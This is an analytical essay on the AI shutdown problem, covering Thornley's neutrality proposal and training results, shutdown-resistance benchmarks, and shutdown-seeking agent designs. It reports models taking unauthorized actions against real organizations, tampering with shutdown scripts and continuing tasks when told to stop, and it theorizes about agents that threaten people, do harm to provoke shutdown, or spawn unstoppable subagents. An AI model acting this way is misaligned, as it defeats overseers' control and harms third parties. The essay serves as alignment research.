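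In a follow-up that September, Anthropic said it believed all 15 systems belonged to security vendors that install new packages to check them for threats. The number therefore overstates the harm to ordinary users, although the model gained access to one vendor's live database.

Like the nanomachines, the package did not need the model's help to run on each new system. But it doesn't seem to have outlasted the model's session. The registry removed it within an hour, and the model was preparing another package when the session timed out. The consequences lasted longer than the session. Anthropic identified this incident and two others on 24 July and notified the three affected organizations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not detected anything, and Anthropic was still working with them on repairs when it published its account three days later.

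A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) between 25 and 28 July is a more literal example. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) describes how Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the run the article describes in most detail, the session ended because its time ran out, but the model's traces were still on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. AISI notified GitHub, which helped remove them and inform the affected users.

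In both cases the model stopped because its session timed out, so neither incident shows whether it would have obeyed an order to stop. The reason for stopping doesn't matter to this objection, because if an operator had switched the model off when the AISI session ended, someone would still have had to remove the traces on GitHub.

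## The view that accepting shutdown is a worthwhile aim by itself

Cleaning up after an agent is easier once it has stopped. After Mythos 5's session in the AISI test ended, the model could not put back the traces that GitHub removed. Someone can therefore accept that floods, brooms and nanomachines may outlast an agent, and still want an agent that stops on request, even though nobody yet knows how to prevent them.

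Elliott Thornley has developed this view furthest. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), he calls an agent shutdownable if it shuts down when people want it to. He notes that this is narrower than corrigibility, which also covers the agent's subagents. The agent must also be useful, because developers who can't have both properties may choose usefulness.

A narrow goal may be easier to train into an agent. Human preferences are complex, and no simple formula captures them, so training an agent always to do what people want could fail. Training it to dislike resisting shutdown runs into a similar difficulty. Delaying shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resistance, but delaying it by doing good work doesn't, and telling them apart again depends on what people want. Thornley looks for a condition simple enough to train reliably, as a third line of defense in case both approaches fail.

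### Three theorems about the button

By Thornley's First Theorem, an agent with a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed will act on it, either preventing or causing the press. The Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will often have such a preference, because an agent has to prefer some outcomes to others to be useful. According to the Third Theorem, an agent patient enough to be useful will accept losses now to prevent or cause a press later, and the more patient it is, the greater the losses it will accept.

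Suppose, with invented numbers, that Mickey's broom is indifferent between a one-hour run that delivers 100 buckets and a two-hour run that delivers 150. If the longer run delivered 151, the broom would prefer it and have a reason to keep Mickey from the switch. If it delivered 149, the broom would prefer the shorter run and have a reason to get itself switched off. Only an exact tie, which is rare, leaves the broom with no reason to influence whether it is switched off.

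Thornley counts both resisting shutdown and seeking it as failures. He thinks shutdown-seeking agents are unlikely to be very useful, though he notes that Goldstein and Robinson disagree. A patient shutdown-seeking agent would also make sacrifices to get its button pressed, and its operators might not like the sacrifices it chose.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* that these theorems and several similar ones all assume complete preferences, so they do not cover agents whose preferences are incomplete. Roughly, complete preferences mean that a tie between two options breaks as soon as either gets slightly better or worse. Thornley, one of the paper's authors, proposes training agents whose preferences are incomplete in one particular way.

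### Preferences between runs of the same length

A trajectory is an agent's whole run, and its length is the time until shutdown. Thornley wants the agent to have preferences between many trajectories of the same length and none between trajectories of different lengths. He says an agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose it, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose each.

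A broom with these preferences would always choose 150 buckets in two hours over 149 in two hours. But it would choose at random between either of those and 100 buckets in one hour, and would still do so if the two-hour total rose to 1,000. Thornley compares this to a person who wavers between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always takes mint with chips over plain mint.

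This seems to imply that the agent would choose at random between allowing shutdown and resisting it. Thornley answers that a competent agent in the real world is never certain how long it will run. It assigns every length some probability whatever it does, so its actions only change the odds. He also expects that a competent agent with no preference among several outcomes won't give anything up to change their odds. For example, if you don't mind which flavor a spinning wheel gives you, you won't bribe the shopkeeper to bias it.

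The agent therefore never gives up anything it values to make one length of run more likely than another. Thornley calls this neutrality and gives the example of an agent that cares only about paperclips. Resisting shutdown would make a longer run much more likely, but the agent would have to give up one paperclip at the start, so it doesn't resist.

| | Paperclips if it stops early | Paperclips if it stops late | Chance of stopping late | Expected paperclips |
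|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An expected-utility maximizer chooses by the last column and resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for early shutdown and for late shutdown. Allowing shutdown is better by one paperclip in each case, so the agent allows it. It acts as if it were certain that it can't affect when it stops. The argument works even for an agent that wants only paperclips, so it doesn't depend on getting the agent's other goals right.

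It does depend on the agent having to give up something to resist shutdown. Thornley describes a paperclip agent that builds its factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of the only shutdown button. The agent has blocked its shutdown without giving up anything. He suggests installing several separate ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

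### What a neutral agent may do and build

Neutrality doesn't limit side effects, and it can remove a reason to avoid them. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent wants to increase its user's bank balance. It can earn $1 by working, with a 1% chance that people shut it down soon afterward, or get $2 by stealing, with a 99% chance. If it isn't shut down then, it will add another $100 either way. An agent that maximized the expected balance would work, because working yields about $100 on average and stealing about $3. The neutral agent steals despite the threat of shutdown, because stealing leaves the balance $1 higher whether it is shut down early ($2 instead of $1) or late ($102 instead of $101).

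Thornley calls this a downside and gives three replies. First, any method short of full alignment will sometimes produce choices that people dislike. Second, the agent will at least let people shut it down. Third, they can then retrain it to avoid illegal actions, and he thinks repeating this process can remove all the bad effects of this recklessness. That seems right for a theft of $2, which can be repaid, but it is much less convincing for damage that nobody can undo.

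He also considers an agent that builds other agents to share its work. If it copies itself, the copies will be neutral too. Making a capable agent that isn't neutral would probably require new training, which would be harder for the agent to do and easier for people to notice. But a neutral copy accepts only its own shutdown and has no reason to stop when somebody stops the original. Mickey would still have to order each of 32 neutral brooms to stop, or give one order that reached them all. An agent can also run a program that somebody else has already written, which requires no training.

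A neutral agent can even have a reason to build a machine that resists shutdown for it. Thornley adapts an example from Soares and colleagues in which a money-making agent awaits a coin toss. If the news is bad (a 50% chance), the agent stops late with $2. The other 50% is good news, split into a 40% chance that it stops early with $2 and a 10% chance that it stops late with $5. Its average over the late endings is therefore $2.50. If it first builds a robot that resists shutdown only after good news, the 40% and 10% chances swap. The late average rises to about $3.33 and the early result is still $2, so a neutral agent builds the robot if it is free.

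If the robot costs $1, the early result falls to $1 and the late average to $2.33. An agent that follows a stronger version of neutrality, which adds up what the agent expects at each length, then doesn't build the robot. Thornley expects such costs to prevent most cases, and expects the cheapest robots to be easy to spot. His theorems don't show how cheap or conspicuous the robots will be, because that depends on engineering.

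### Training agents to be neutral

Cullen and colleagues tested whether training can produce same-length preferences. Their method lowers the reward for choosing the same run length repeatedly. The agent plays through the same small world 32 times in a row and can't remember how long its earlier runs lasted. Its reward for a coin is the coin's value divided by the most it could have collected in a run of that length, multiplied by λ^(a − (i−1)/k), where λ is a number between 0 and 1, *i* is the number of the current run, *k* is the number of available lengths and *a* is how many times the agent has already chosen this length.

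With λ = 0.9 and two run lengths, an agent that has chosen the long run twice gets a multiplier of 0.9 for choosing it a third time and about 1.11 for switching to the short one. Since it can't remember which length it has chosen less often, its best policy is to choose at random and then collect as much as it can in that run.

The first experiments used grids of at most 25 squares, where the agent collected coins and could step on a button that delayed shutdown. Neutrality was scored from 0, for always choosing the same length of time before shutdown, to 1, for choosing equally between two lengths. On 200 grids not seen in training, two versions of the agent scored 0.75 and 0.77, while agents with an ordinary reward scored 0. The neutral agents also collected 74% of the coins available for their chosen length, compared with 67% and 64% for the ordinary agents. Cullen and colleagues had not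 expected this, and they suspect that the randomness kept the neutral agents from overfitting to the training grids.

They then trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on multiple-choice descriptions of such grids. On 1,000 new questions, it chose the short run 564 times and the long run 436 times, and always took the best coin available for that length. The ordinary version pressed the delay button every time.

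In a further test, closer to real resistance, the model faced 100 scenarios in which it could influence a human overseer, raising its expected reward but reducing oversight. The ordinary version did so 91% of the time and the neutral version 47%. That is a large drop, but choosing at random between two options would give 50%. Thornley predicts that a neutral agent will reliably leave the overseer alone when influencing them has a downside, and this result doesn't show that the model had learned to do that. Cullen and colleagues leave a proper test of the prediction to future work.

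The team also posted results for two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, under the title *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. In the test, models could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. Training roughly halved the average probability that they would do this. Qwen's average fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Influencing shutdown was each model's most likely choice on more than half of the prompts before training, and on 1% or fewer afterward. The training worked only partly, because a fully neutral agent would never give anything up to influence shutdown.

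None of the coin-collecting tests could have detected a subagent or a side effect, because the agents could only move around a grid or pick one of five answers. They had no way to start anything that might keep running after shutdown.

### What tests of current models measure

Models in Schlatter and colleagues' experiment with maths problems could interfere with the shutdown script because they had access to it. Grok 4 got round it 72% of the time even after a plain instruction to comply. Thorstad adds that a clearer instruction, to allow shutdown even if it interrupted the task, reduced this only to 67%. Telling the model that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced it to 2%. The follow-up at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in three models by explaining that the shutdown was meant to replace them with a more capable system, which is hard to reconcile with a strong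 drive for self-preservation. The original experiment counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer later problems, so a model that stopped answering but left another process running would have passed.

ShutdownMod covers many more situations. Biyani and colleagues cut recorded sessions at ten points and inserted one of six messages, including a bare order to stop, a production emergency and a warning about the compute budget. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or first ask for the operator's signature to be checked. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 failed to comply in at most 0.3% of cases on each of the three task sets. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on command-line tasks.

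Doubt about who sent the order explains only some of the failures. In the recorded conversations with developers, 61% of failures came after the check had confirmed that the order was genuine. In most failures on the two benchmarks, the models proposed more commands for the task instead of openly refusing, so an operator who watched only for refusals would miss them. Kimi K3 treated the budget warning as a reason to hurry, writing "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

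Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent could get a perfect score by manipulating its operator into never asking it to stop. They tested only goals given in the models' instructions, and a model with a hidden goal of its own might resist more. Some models may also have recognized the tests. When other AI systems rated how likely each transcript was to be a test, the two benchmarks averaged about 0.95 and 0.98, compared with 0.79 for the developer conversations.

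ShutdownMod measures only a single agent's reply. The researchers replayed recordings instead of interrupting live processes, and they state that an agent's choice to terminate does not show that even the agent itself will stay shut down. So the low failure rates are good evidence only that most leading models will usually agree to stop when they can verify the order.

### Thorstad's doubts about the danger and the price

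Thorstad questions whether capable agents would resist shutdown in the cases that matter most, where continuing would cause an existential catastrophe. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but drops it when told to. Thornley's First Theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A request can change that preference, because it is evidence that continuing may be disastrous. An agent that respects human wishes may also care about whether it has ignored a request, whereas the theorem assumes that it cares only about what happens afterwards.

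Thornley argues that training an agent to dislike tampering with its button would be difficult. Thorstad replies that the agent needs this training only if it is already willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. That is a much stronger assumption than imperfect alignment. He gives the example of his dog, which often disobeys him but won't eat him.

Thorstad makes a similar objection to a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training, however strangely that function ranks situations the agent has never encountered. Under this assumption, few of the possible agents would choose shutdown in a new situation. Thorstad replies that current models generalize better than this, and that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino snake either.

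He objects to the experimental evidence because Schlatter and colleagues studied only one task, no serious harm was at stake, and most of the persistent resistance came from one model, Grok 4. ShutdownMod, published four months later, weakens the first and third objections. Its failures occur in three kinds of software work and mostly in Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models, while Grok 4.6 fails in at most 0.4% of cases. But no lives depended on these tasks either, so the tests don't resolve his main doubt.

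He also objects that a neutral agent gives up the benefits of a longer run even when a longer run would be harmless. If a grid offered 2 coins in a short run and 100 in a long one, an ordinary agent would take 100 and a neutral agent would average 51. Adding coins to the long run increases the loss without limit. The high usefulness scores don't reflect this loss because they compare the agent only with the best it could have done in a run of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this measure isn't what people ordinarily mean by "useful".

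The loss may be smaller outside the grids, where pressing one button doesn't fix the length of the run. Thornley argues that a neutral agent can still invest for the long term. It can choose $3 later over $1 now, because it considers what it would gain if it were still running. But it won't give anything up to stay running, even to finish valuable work. That unwillingness also makes it accept shutdown, so designers can't remove the drawback without weakening the protection. For today's leading models, clear instructions and verified orders seem to get compliance with less loss. Neutrality would be more useful in an agent with hidden goals that it wouldn't give up when asked, and these experiments don't establish how likely such an agent is.

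### What the view concedes

Thornley's strongest argument for the narrow aim is that it gives people more than one try. A common worry is that alignment has to work the first time, because a misaligned agent won't allow a second attempt. With a neutral agent, people only have to get its lack of preference about run lengths right the first time. They can then stop it and correct its other goals as often as they need to.

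This concedes a lot to the critics. Each new attempt starts in the world the previous one left, and retraining an agent won't undo the damage it has already done. Thornley's reasons for expecting subagents to be neutral also don't ensure that the subagents will stop together.

But the critics also need the AI to accept shutdown. Yudkowsky's abort button would call off the AI's plan, so an AI that wanted to finish painting the car would have a reason to keep people from pressing it, or to build nanomachines that did not respond to it. His example avoids this problem by giving the AI a utility function that already makes it obey.

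## What a shutdown-seeking agent may do before it stops

An agent whose only goal is to be shut down has no reason to keep people away from its off-switch, but its goal also gives it no reason to avoid causing harm before it stops. It would rank a plan that stops it with probability 0.99 and destroys a city above one that stops it with probability 0.98 and does no damage.

Conitzer begins his proposal by listing ways it could fail. The AI might shut itself down by blowing up the world. It might first release other powerful AI systems, for example to make sure that its shutdown succeeded. It might also put off a shutdown it could already carry out and do unwanted things in the meantime, such as making major changes to the world so that its plan couldn't fail or so that it had backup plans. Conitzer later adds that an agent that can't yet reach its shutdown button may gather power, possibly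 in order to reach it.

### Preparing so that the attempt cannot fail

Goldstein and Robinson argue that the risk of being blocked would deter an agent from preparing before it presses the off-switch. Whether that is true depends on three probabilities. Let *p* be the chance that pressing now works, *q* the chance that pressing works after preparation, and *b* the chance that somebody permanently blocks the agent while it prepares. If the agent gets only one attempt, it does better to prepare when (1 − *b*)*q* > *p*, or equivalently when *b* < 1 − *p*/*q*.

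Suppose, with invented numbers, that pressing now works with probability 0.98 and that preparation raises this to 0.999. Preparing is then the better choice if the risk of being blocked is below 1 − 0.98/0.999, or about 1.9%. At a risk of 5%, preparing succeeds with probability 0.949, so the agent presses now. At a risk of 0.1%, preparing succeeds with probability 0.998, so the agent prepares. The comparison leaves out the effects of preparation on anyone else, so the agent would take over a power station to raise its chance of success by less than two percentage points.

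The reassurance therefore weakens as the agent becomes harder to block. People could probably catch a weak agent during its preparations. But the shutdown goal is meant as a failsafe for an agent more capable than its makers expected, which people are least likely to catch.

A more reliable button helps, because the agent then has less to gain from preparation. But the agent acts on its own estimate of the button's reliability, and it can't test the button without stopping. Conitzer worries that a sophisticated AI might wonder whether its situation is a simulation. An agent with that doubt could consider the button much less reliable than its designers do.

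Impatience also discourages such preparation. If the agent values shutdown 1% less for each day it has to wait, shutting down after two days of preparation is worth at most 0.999 × 0.99², or about 0.979, so it presses the button now. This fits Thornley's result that more patient agents will sacrifice more to manipulate their shutdown buttons. But designers can't make the agent as impatient as possible, because they also want it to work for its shutdown, perhaps for months, and an impatient agent has more reason to look for a quicker way to shut down.

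### Destructive shutdowns and guards against a restart

A shutdown-seeking agent with access to a bomb might destroy itself along with a large part of the population. Goldstein and Robinson mention this in a footnote, and add that the agent's behavior depends heavily on what it counts as itself. If it regards splitting into two new agents as a kind of death, it could reach its goal by splitting, which would leave both new agents running. A reviewer of their paper suggested a more dangerous view, that the agent is identical with all its copies and with similar versions of itself. An agent with this view might try to destroy the whole world to make sure they were all off.

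An agent that wants to stay off also has to consider the people who could turn it back on. In the forum discussion of Goldstein and Robinson's 2023 draft, one commenter suggested that it might permanently disempower humanity before shutting down, to remove the small chance that people would revive it. Another imagined it starting a nuclear war so that nobody would be left to restart, repair or power it.

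An agent that wants to stay off needs defenses against being repaired, so it may have reason to entrench itself. The draft had proposed that agents seeking permanent shutdown would be less likely to do this, since they don't need to protect themselves while they are off. That seems right about defenses against being destroyed. But the agent would also have good reason to expect a restart. Goldstein and Robinson want developers to learn from a shutdown and try again with a new version, and Conitzer fears that developers will turn the same system back on with a stronger inner sandbox. If the agent thought of the next version as itself, the developers' normal response to a shutdown would threaten its goal.

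Designers could instead give the agent the goal of stopping once, with no preference about what happens afterward. One commenter objected that the agent might then arrange to turn itself on again "and then do whatever". This isn't much of a worry for an agent with no other goal, because it gains nothing by coming back. But Conitzer's agent also has the goal of doing its assigned work, so if any shutdown satisfied its first goal, it could set a timer to restart itself, stop for a second, and resume work.

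### Doing harm so that people press the button

So far the agent has been able to press the button itself. If only people can press it, the agent has to influence them, and *Corrigibility* contains a theorem about when the agent has an incentive to do so.

In the model that Soares and colleagues use, the agent receives the ordinary value U_N if the programmers leave the button alone after its first action. If they press it, the agent receives c_high for shutting down and a smaller amount, c_low, for anything else. Let v_N(a) be the value of a first action a if nobody presses the button, and let p(Pr; a) be the probability of a press after that action. The theorem compares a default action, a\*, with an action a⁺ that is worse for the ordinary goal but makes a press more likely:

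v_N(a\*) > v_N(a⁺) and p(Pr; a\*) < p(Pr; a⁺)

By Theorem 2, there is a number ζ such that the agent expects more utility from a⁺ than from a\* if c_high is greater than ζ. So an agent that values shutdown enough will accept doing worse on its ordinary goal to get the button pressed.

The paper leaves out the algebra because it mirrors the proof of Theorem 1, which covers an agent that pays to prevent a press. Let χ be the cost, v_N(a\*) − v_N(a⁺), and let δ be the increase in the probability of a press. Comparing the two expected utilities gives

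ζ = v_N(a\*) + (1 − p(Pr; a⁺)) × χ/δ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary work is worth 10 and the button has a 5% chance of being pressed. Damaging the laboratory reduces the value of the work to 6 but raises the chance of a press to 85%. Then χ is 4, δ is 0.8 and the threshold ζ is 10 + 0.15 × 4/0.8, or 10.75. If shutdown is worth 11, the expected value is 10.05 for working and 10.25 for doing the damage. So the agent will choose damage whenever shutdown is worth over 7.5% more than ordinary work. If the agent found a form of damage that reduced the value of its work by 0.4 instead of 4, the threshold would fall to 10.075. More capable agents will tend to find ways to get the button pressed with less loss to their work, so designers would have to set the value of shutdown more and more precisely.

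Harm is not part of the theorem. An honest report of a dangerous fault could also take the agent some work and make a press more likely, and Soares and colleagues acknowledge that not all such actions are manipulative. Their argument about harm comes from the button's purpose. Programmers press it when the system behaves badly, so an agent that strongly wants them to press it has a reason to behave badly.

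Goldstein and Robinson's agent is an extreme case. It has no ordinary goal to sacrifice, so χ is 0, and it should choose whatever makes its shutdown most likely.

Making shutdown exactly as valuable as continuing doesn't fully solve this either. Under the utility indifference method in *Corrigibility*, the agent chooses its first action as if nobody will press the button. Suppose its ordinary goal scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so just watching the coin is worth 5 on average. But the agent could build a small arm that presses the button after tails. If the button then remains unpressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the agent values this plan at 10. An agent that couldn't reach the button might commit itself to something destructive after any bad news, so that people would press the button.

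### The exchange about threats

A commenter on Goldstein and Robinson's draft objected that an AI trying very hard to get shut down has a strong incentive to anger people into doing it, if that is easier than finishing its task. This might not matter much for small, easy tasks, but failing catastrophically is far easier than succeeding at the tasks people most want from a very capable AI, such as automating safety research. The commenter compared this to "suicide by cop" and saw no convincing reason for the AI to stop at threats. Even after it had caused harm, people would have a reason to shut it down as long as it could do more harm if left running, though it might leave enough operators alive to do so.

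Another commenter replied that this was no more of a risk for a shutdown goal than for any other goal that depends on what people do. An AI that wants to make staples can threaten to blow up a building unless someone gives it $100 for a staples factory. The first commenter thought the staple maker was less worrying because people it threatens will try to switch it off, which it doesn't want. The shutdown-seeking AI takes no such risk, because being switched off is what it demanded. People also have more reason to give in to it, because an AI that is off can't blow up the building, whereas the staple maker might take the money and still carry out its threat.

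I think the first commenter has the better of this exchange.

People ordinarily respond to a dangerous machine by switching it off. This deters dangerous behavior in an agent that wants to make staples, but rewards the same behavior in an agent that wants to be shut down.

The draft answered that if such an AI manipulated people successfully, "the only result" would be that it shut down, and developers could begin again with another. This answer holds for an agent that talks its operator into pressing the button, but it leaves out any damage the agent did to persuade people who wouldn't listen. The published paper no longer relies on this answer, and in it Goldstein and Robinson accept that a manipulative AI might behave in "the most annoying or dangerous ways possible".

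Their published answer is to make misbehavior a poor route to shutdown. They imagine an AI that is supposed to make cute pictures of animals but makes disturbing ones so that people will turn it off. Developers could respond with a "slow shutdown", reducing its computing power until it is almost off and can't do anything to speed up the process. If shutdown means using less computing power than some threshold, they would have to hold the AI just above that threshold. An agent that values shutdown 1% less for each day of waiting would lose about a quarter of that value over a 30-day delay. A perfectly patient agent would lose nothing if shutdown eventually came. Developers would also learn of the misbehavior only after it happened, which is acceptable for disturbing pictures but not for a first attempt that kills people.

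The commenter who defended the shutdown goal proposed instead that people commit to complying immediately with any plausible threat from such an AI. This would destroy its immediate usefulness, but developers would then have to keep improving its alignment. If the AI believed the commitment, it would have little reason to carry out a threat, but also little reason to work, since a threat would be quicker. The same problem would arise if operators agreed to shut it down whenever it asked politely. The agent works because operators withhold shutdown, but withholding it also makes harm a useful way for the agent to get shut down.

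A footnote in the draft suggested two kinds of shutdown, a "happy" one that the agent wants and a "sad" one that it wants to avoid, each with its own button. People could threaten a manipulative AI with the sad button. But the agent would then have a reason to keep people from pressing that button, which brings back the original shutdown problem. Suppose a happy shutdown is worth 1, a sad one is worth 0, and staying on is worth 0.3 because the agent might still earn a happy shutdown. An agent caught doing harm would then resist the sad button. Raising the value of a sad shutdown above 0.3 would remove the reason to resist it but give the agent a reason to provoke it. Only a value of exactly 0.3 avoids both problems, and Goldstein and Robinson hoped to avoid such precise balancing.

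Conitzer's design suggests a better answer: make shutdown easier to reach for any agent that could do serious harm. If an AI can't leave the inner sandbox but can manipulate people through its text channel, he concludes that the inner sandbox is too strong. A contributor to the forum discussion of *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* similarly argued that if developers increase an AI's abilities in small steps, it will become able to shut itself down, and will do so, before it becomes very dangerous. Both answers require the AI to be able to shut itself down before it can do serious harm. This is hard to ensure, because causing damage often takes less skill than getting past the barriers to shutdown.

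### Staying on to collect the reward

An agent may also delay shutdown because its training has given it a slightly wrong goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies reward functions that give credit for steps toward a goal as well as for the goal itself. A system can end up with such a reward function when it learns its rewards from people's choices. For example, someone who dislikes vegetables may choose them over ice cream only to be healthy, but the system may conclude that eating vegetables is rewarding in itself.

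The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. To reach the final goal, which gives a large reward M, it must pass through an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. It can stay in the intermediate state indefinitely. After reaching the goal, it returns to the common state, where each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε.

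With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on earns an average true reward of about 0.97 per step. If the learned reward mistakenly gives 5 for being in the intermediate state but is otherwise correct, moving on earns about 1.03 per step under the learned reward, while staying earns 5. The agent therefore stays, and its true average reward is −1, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight mixing of means and ends produces this result in their example if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

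They then apply the idea to shutdown. If people want an agent to shut down, steps toward shutdown are useful, and a learned reward may include credit for them. The agent may then stay on to keep collecting that credit. In Goldstein and Robinson's locked room, for instance, an agent rewarded for approaching the door might walk up to it, back away and approach it again. Shutdown is especially vulnerable to this mistake because an agent can collect the reward for shutting down only once.

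The application to shutdown rests on argument rather than experiment, and the theorem covers only the three-state example. But something similar has happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. A 2018 study trained an agent on rewards learned from people, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely because it received learned reward for being there.

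Goldstein and Robinson propose rewarding only the button press, which would avoid the problem. But an untrained agent may take a long time to find the button, so designers might also reward progress toward it to speed up learning. Marklund and colleagues cite a known method for adding such rewards without changing which behavior is best. Penalizing the agent for every step it remains on would also work, if the penalty were larger than anything the agent could earn by approaching the door.

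Conitzer describes a stranger reason for delay. Some theories of rational choice recommend the action that would be the best evidence of a good outcome, even if it doesn't cause that outcome. An agent following such a theory might help similar AIs shut down before stopping itself, because its helpfulness would be evidence that they would help it. He suggests making the goal to shut down "without outside help from other AIs", which might prevent this delay. He admits that the scenario may seem fanciful, and it is much less likely in current systems than an agent that puts off stopping until it has finished its work.

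### What "quickly and gracefully" would rule out

Conitzer suggests making "gracefully and quickly" part of the agent's goal. The two adverbs deal with different problems.

The "quickly" clause would rule out long preparations, finishing the secondary task first, and pacing in front of the door, if the agent had really learned it. It wouldn't rule out the bomb, because that method is quick. The clause could even make an agent that can't reach its own button more dangerous. If doing the assigned work would lead to a shutdown in six months and a serious accident would lead to one this afternoon, an agent that wants to stop quickly has more reason to cause the accident.

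"Gracefully" has to rule out the remaining harms, including blowing up the world, disabling everyone who might restart the agent, hurting people so that they press the button, and making preparations that are fast but damaging. It must apply from the moment the agent starts working, because an agent that provokes a shutdown does the harm before anyone reaches for the button.

The clause must also impose a large enough penalty. In the earlier illustration, preparing raised the probability of success by about 0.018 for an agent with a 0.1% risk of being blocked. A penalty of 0.01 for taking over a power station would still leave that agent with a reason to do it, but a penalty of 0.02 would not. Designers would therefore need a way to measure how much the agent changes the world and a large enough penalty for those changes. Impact regularization tries to provide both.

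## Whether shutdown reaches copies, subprocesses and successors

Designers who want an agent to shut down "gracefully and quickly" also have to specify what shuts down. If the specification covers only the agent itself, the agent could satisfy it while other programs it has started carry on with its work.

### The suspended broom

In the talk MIRI published, Soares considers adding a suspend button to the cauldron-filling program. The broom scores 1 for a full cauldron while the button is off, and 1 for being suspended while it is on. Soares points out that the broom could use any loophole in the definition of "suspended" to score 1 whether or not Mickey presses the button. It could satisfy the definition itself and leave a child agent, or a subprocess it had started, to fill the cauldron.

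The hedge is worthwhile whenever the broom has any doubt about the button. If it is 99% sure that Mickey has pressed the button, suspending itself and leaving nothing running scores 0.99 on average. If it first starts a child with a 90% chance of filling the cauldron, the average rises to 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.999. So the broom has a reason to start the child even when it is almost certain that Mickey wants the work to stop.

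An agent whose only goal is its own shutdown has no other task to safeguard. But Conitzer's two-goal agent also has assigned work, and starting a worker before pressing the button might help with that work without making the agent's own shutdown less likely. Goldstein and Robinson's agent could start workers too, because finishing its job is how it gets shut down. In both cases, the workers could keep running after the agent shuts down.

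### Why an indifferent agent won't pay for a stop function

Designers might hope that an agent with no objection to its own off-switch would put off-switches in whatever it builds. Soares and colleagues proved that this fails for utility indifference, the method that makes a press and no press equally valuable to the agent. Let *a* be the agent's first action. If nobody presses the button, the agent receives its ordinary value, U_N. If somebody does, it receives the shutdown value U_S plus a correction:

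f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

E stands for the value the agent expects. The first term gives the agent the value it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, which removes its reason to prevent a press. The second term subtracts whatever it expects to gain from shutting down, which removes the simplest reason to cause a press. After any action a, pressing and not pressing are therefore both worth E[U_N | no press; a], and the probability of a press drops out of the calculation. Until somebody presses the button, the agent acts exactly like one that pursues U_N and believes nobody ever will.

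In the paper's example, an agent starting a construction project will write the software that controls all the heavy machinery. It could make the machinery stop safely when somebody presses the button. Even if U_S includes a severe penalty for machinery that keeps running, the agent won't accept any loss of U_N to add this function, not even the loss from using a little extra time or computing power.

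In a made-up example, the agent loses 0.1 of its ordinary value by including the stop function. If it leaves the function out and somebody presses the button, it receives a penalty of a million.

| | No stop function | Stop function |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value if nobody presses | 100 | 99.9 |
| Shutdown value if somebody presses | −1,000,000 | 0 |
| Correction | 1,000,100 | 99.9 |
| Total if somebody presses | 100 | 99.9 |

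The correction cancels the whole penalty, so the agent leaves out the stop function, even if a button press is 99% likely. After the press, the agent would switch to pursuing U_S and try to stop the machinery, but the software it had written would be unable to respond.

Under the theorem, the agent would be indifferent to including a stop function if doing so took no effort or resources, and it would include one that helped the construction work, for example by preventing collisions. But writing and testing extra code usually takes some effort, so the agent has a reason to leave the function out. Soares adds in his talk that such an agent would approve updates that delete references to the button as dead code, since it acts as if that code will never run.

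Soares and colleagues trace the failure to a conflict between two of their own requirements. An agent has to give up some U_N to make its subagents obey, so it can't also act exactly like a U_N maximizer before the button is pressed. They leave open how much it should give up. They reject "at all costs" because the agent might then use significant resources checking and rechecking that it could shut down. They report that another version of indifference, by their co-author Stuart Armstrong, avoids this failure but leads the agent to act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

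They are also wary of simply penalizing an agent for building others without shutdown buttons. They argue in detail about deception, where a penalty for deceiving programmers would give an agent a reason to look for ways of influencing them that the penalty doesn't cover. An agent penalized for building unstoppable subagents could similarly look for helpers that don't count as agents, such as the hose from the river.

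### Whether a shutdown-seeking parent would build shutdown-seeking children

The theorem doesn't apply directly to a shutdown-seeking agent, because such an agent plans for its button instead of ignoring it. Still, Goldstein and Robinson acknowledged in a footnote to their 2023 draft that their agent might build others with different goals. If operators promised to shut the agent down once it had made enough paperclips, it might create specialized agents for parts of the job, and those could be dangerous if they didn't seek shutdown themselves.

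They didn't think this was a serious problem, because an AI designing a subagent would be in much the same position as people designing an AI. It would worry that the subagent might learn the wrong goal or pursue the right one in an undesirable way, so it would want a safe design. Since a shutdown goal suits any task, they thought a shutdown-seeking AI might well build shutdown-seeking subagents.

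The first part of this argument is sound. A subagent that wrecked the paperclip factory would delay the parent's shutdown, so the parent has a reason to prevent that. But the parent needs the subagent to be safe only for the parent's purposes, and mostly just until the parent is off.

A commenter on the draft gave the example of operators who ask a shutdown-seeking AI for a software assistant that does safety research, and offer access to the shutdown button in return. It may be easier for the AI to keep the assistant under control than to give it a safe goal. The operators check that the assistant is useful and let the AI shut down. Nothing then restrains the assistant, and it starts trying to escape human control.

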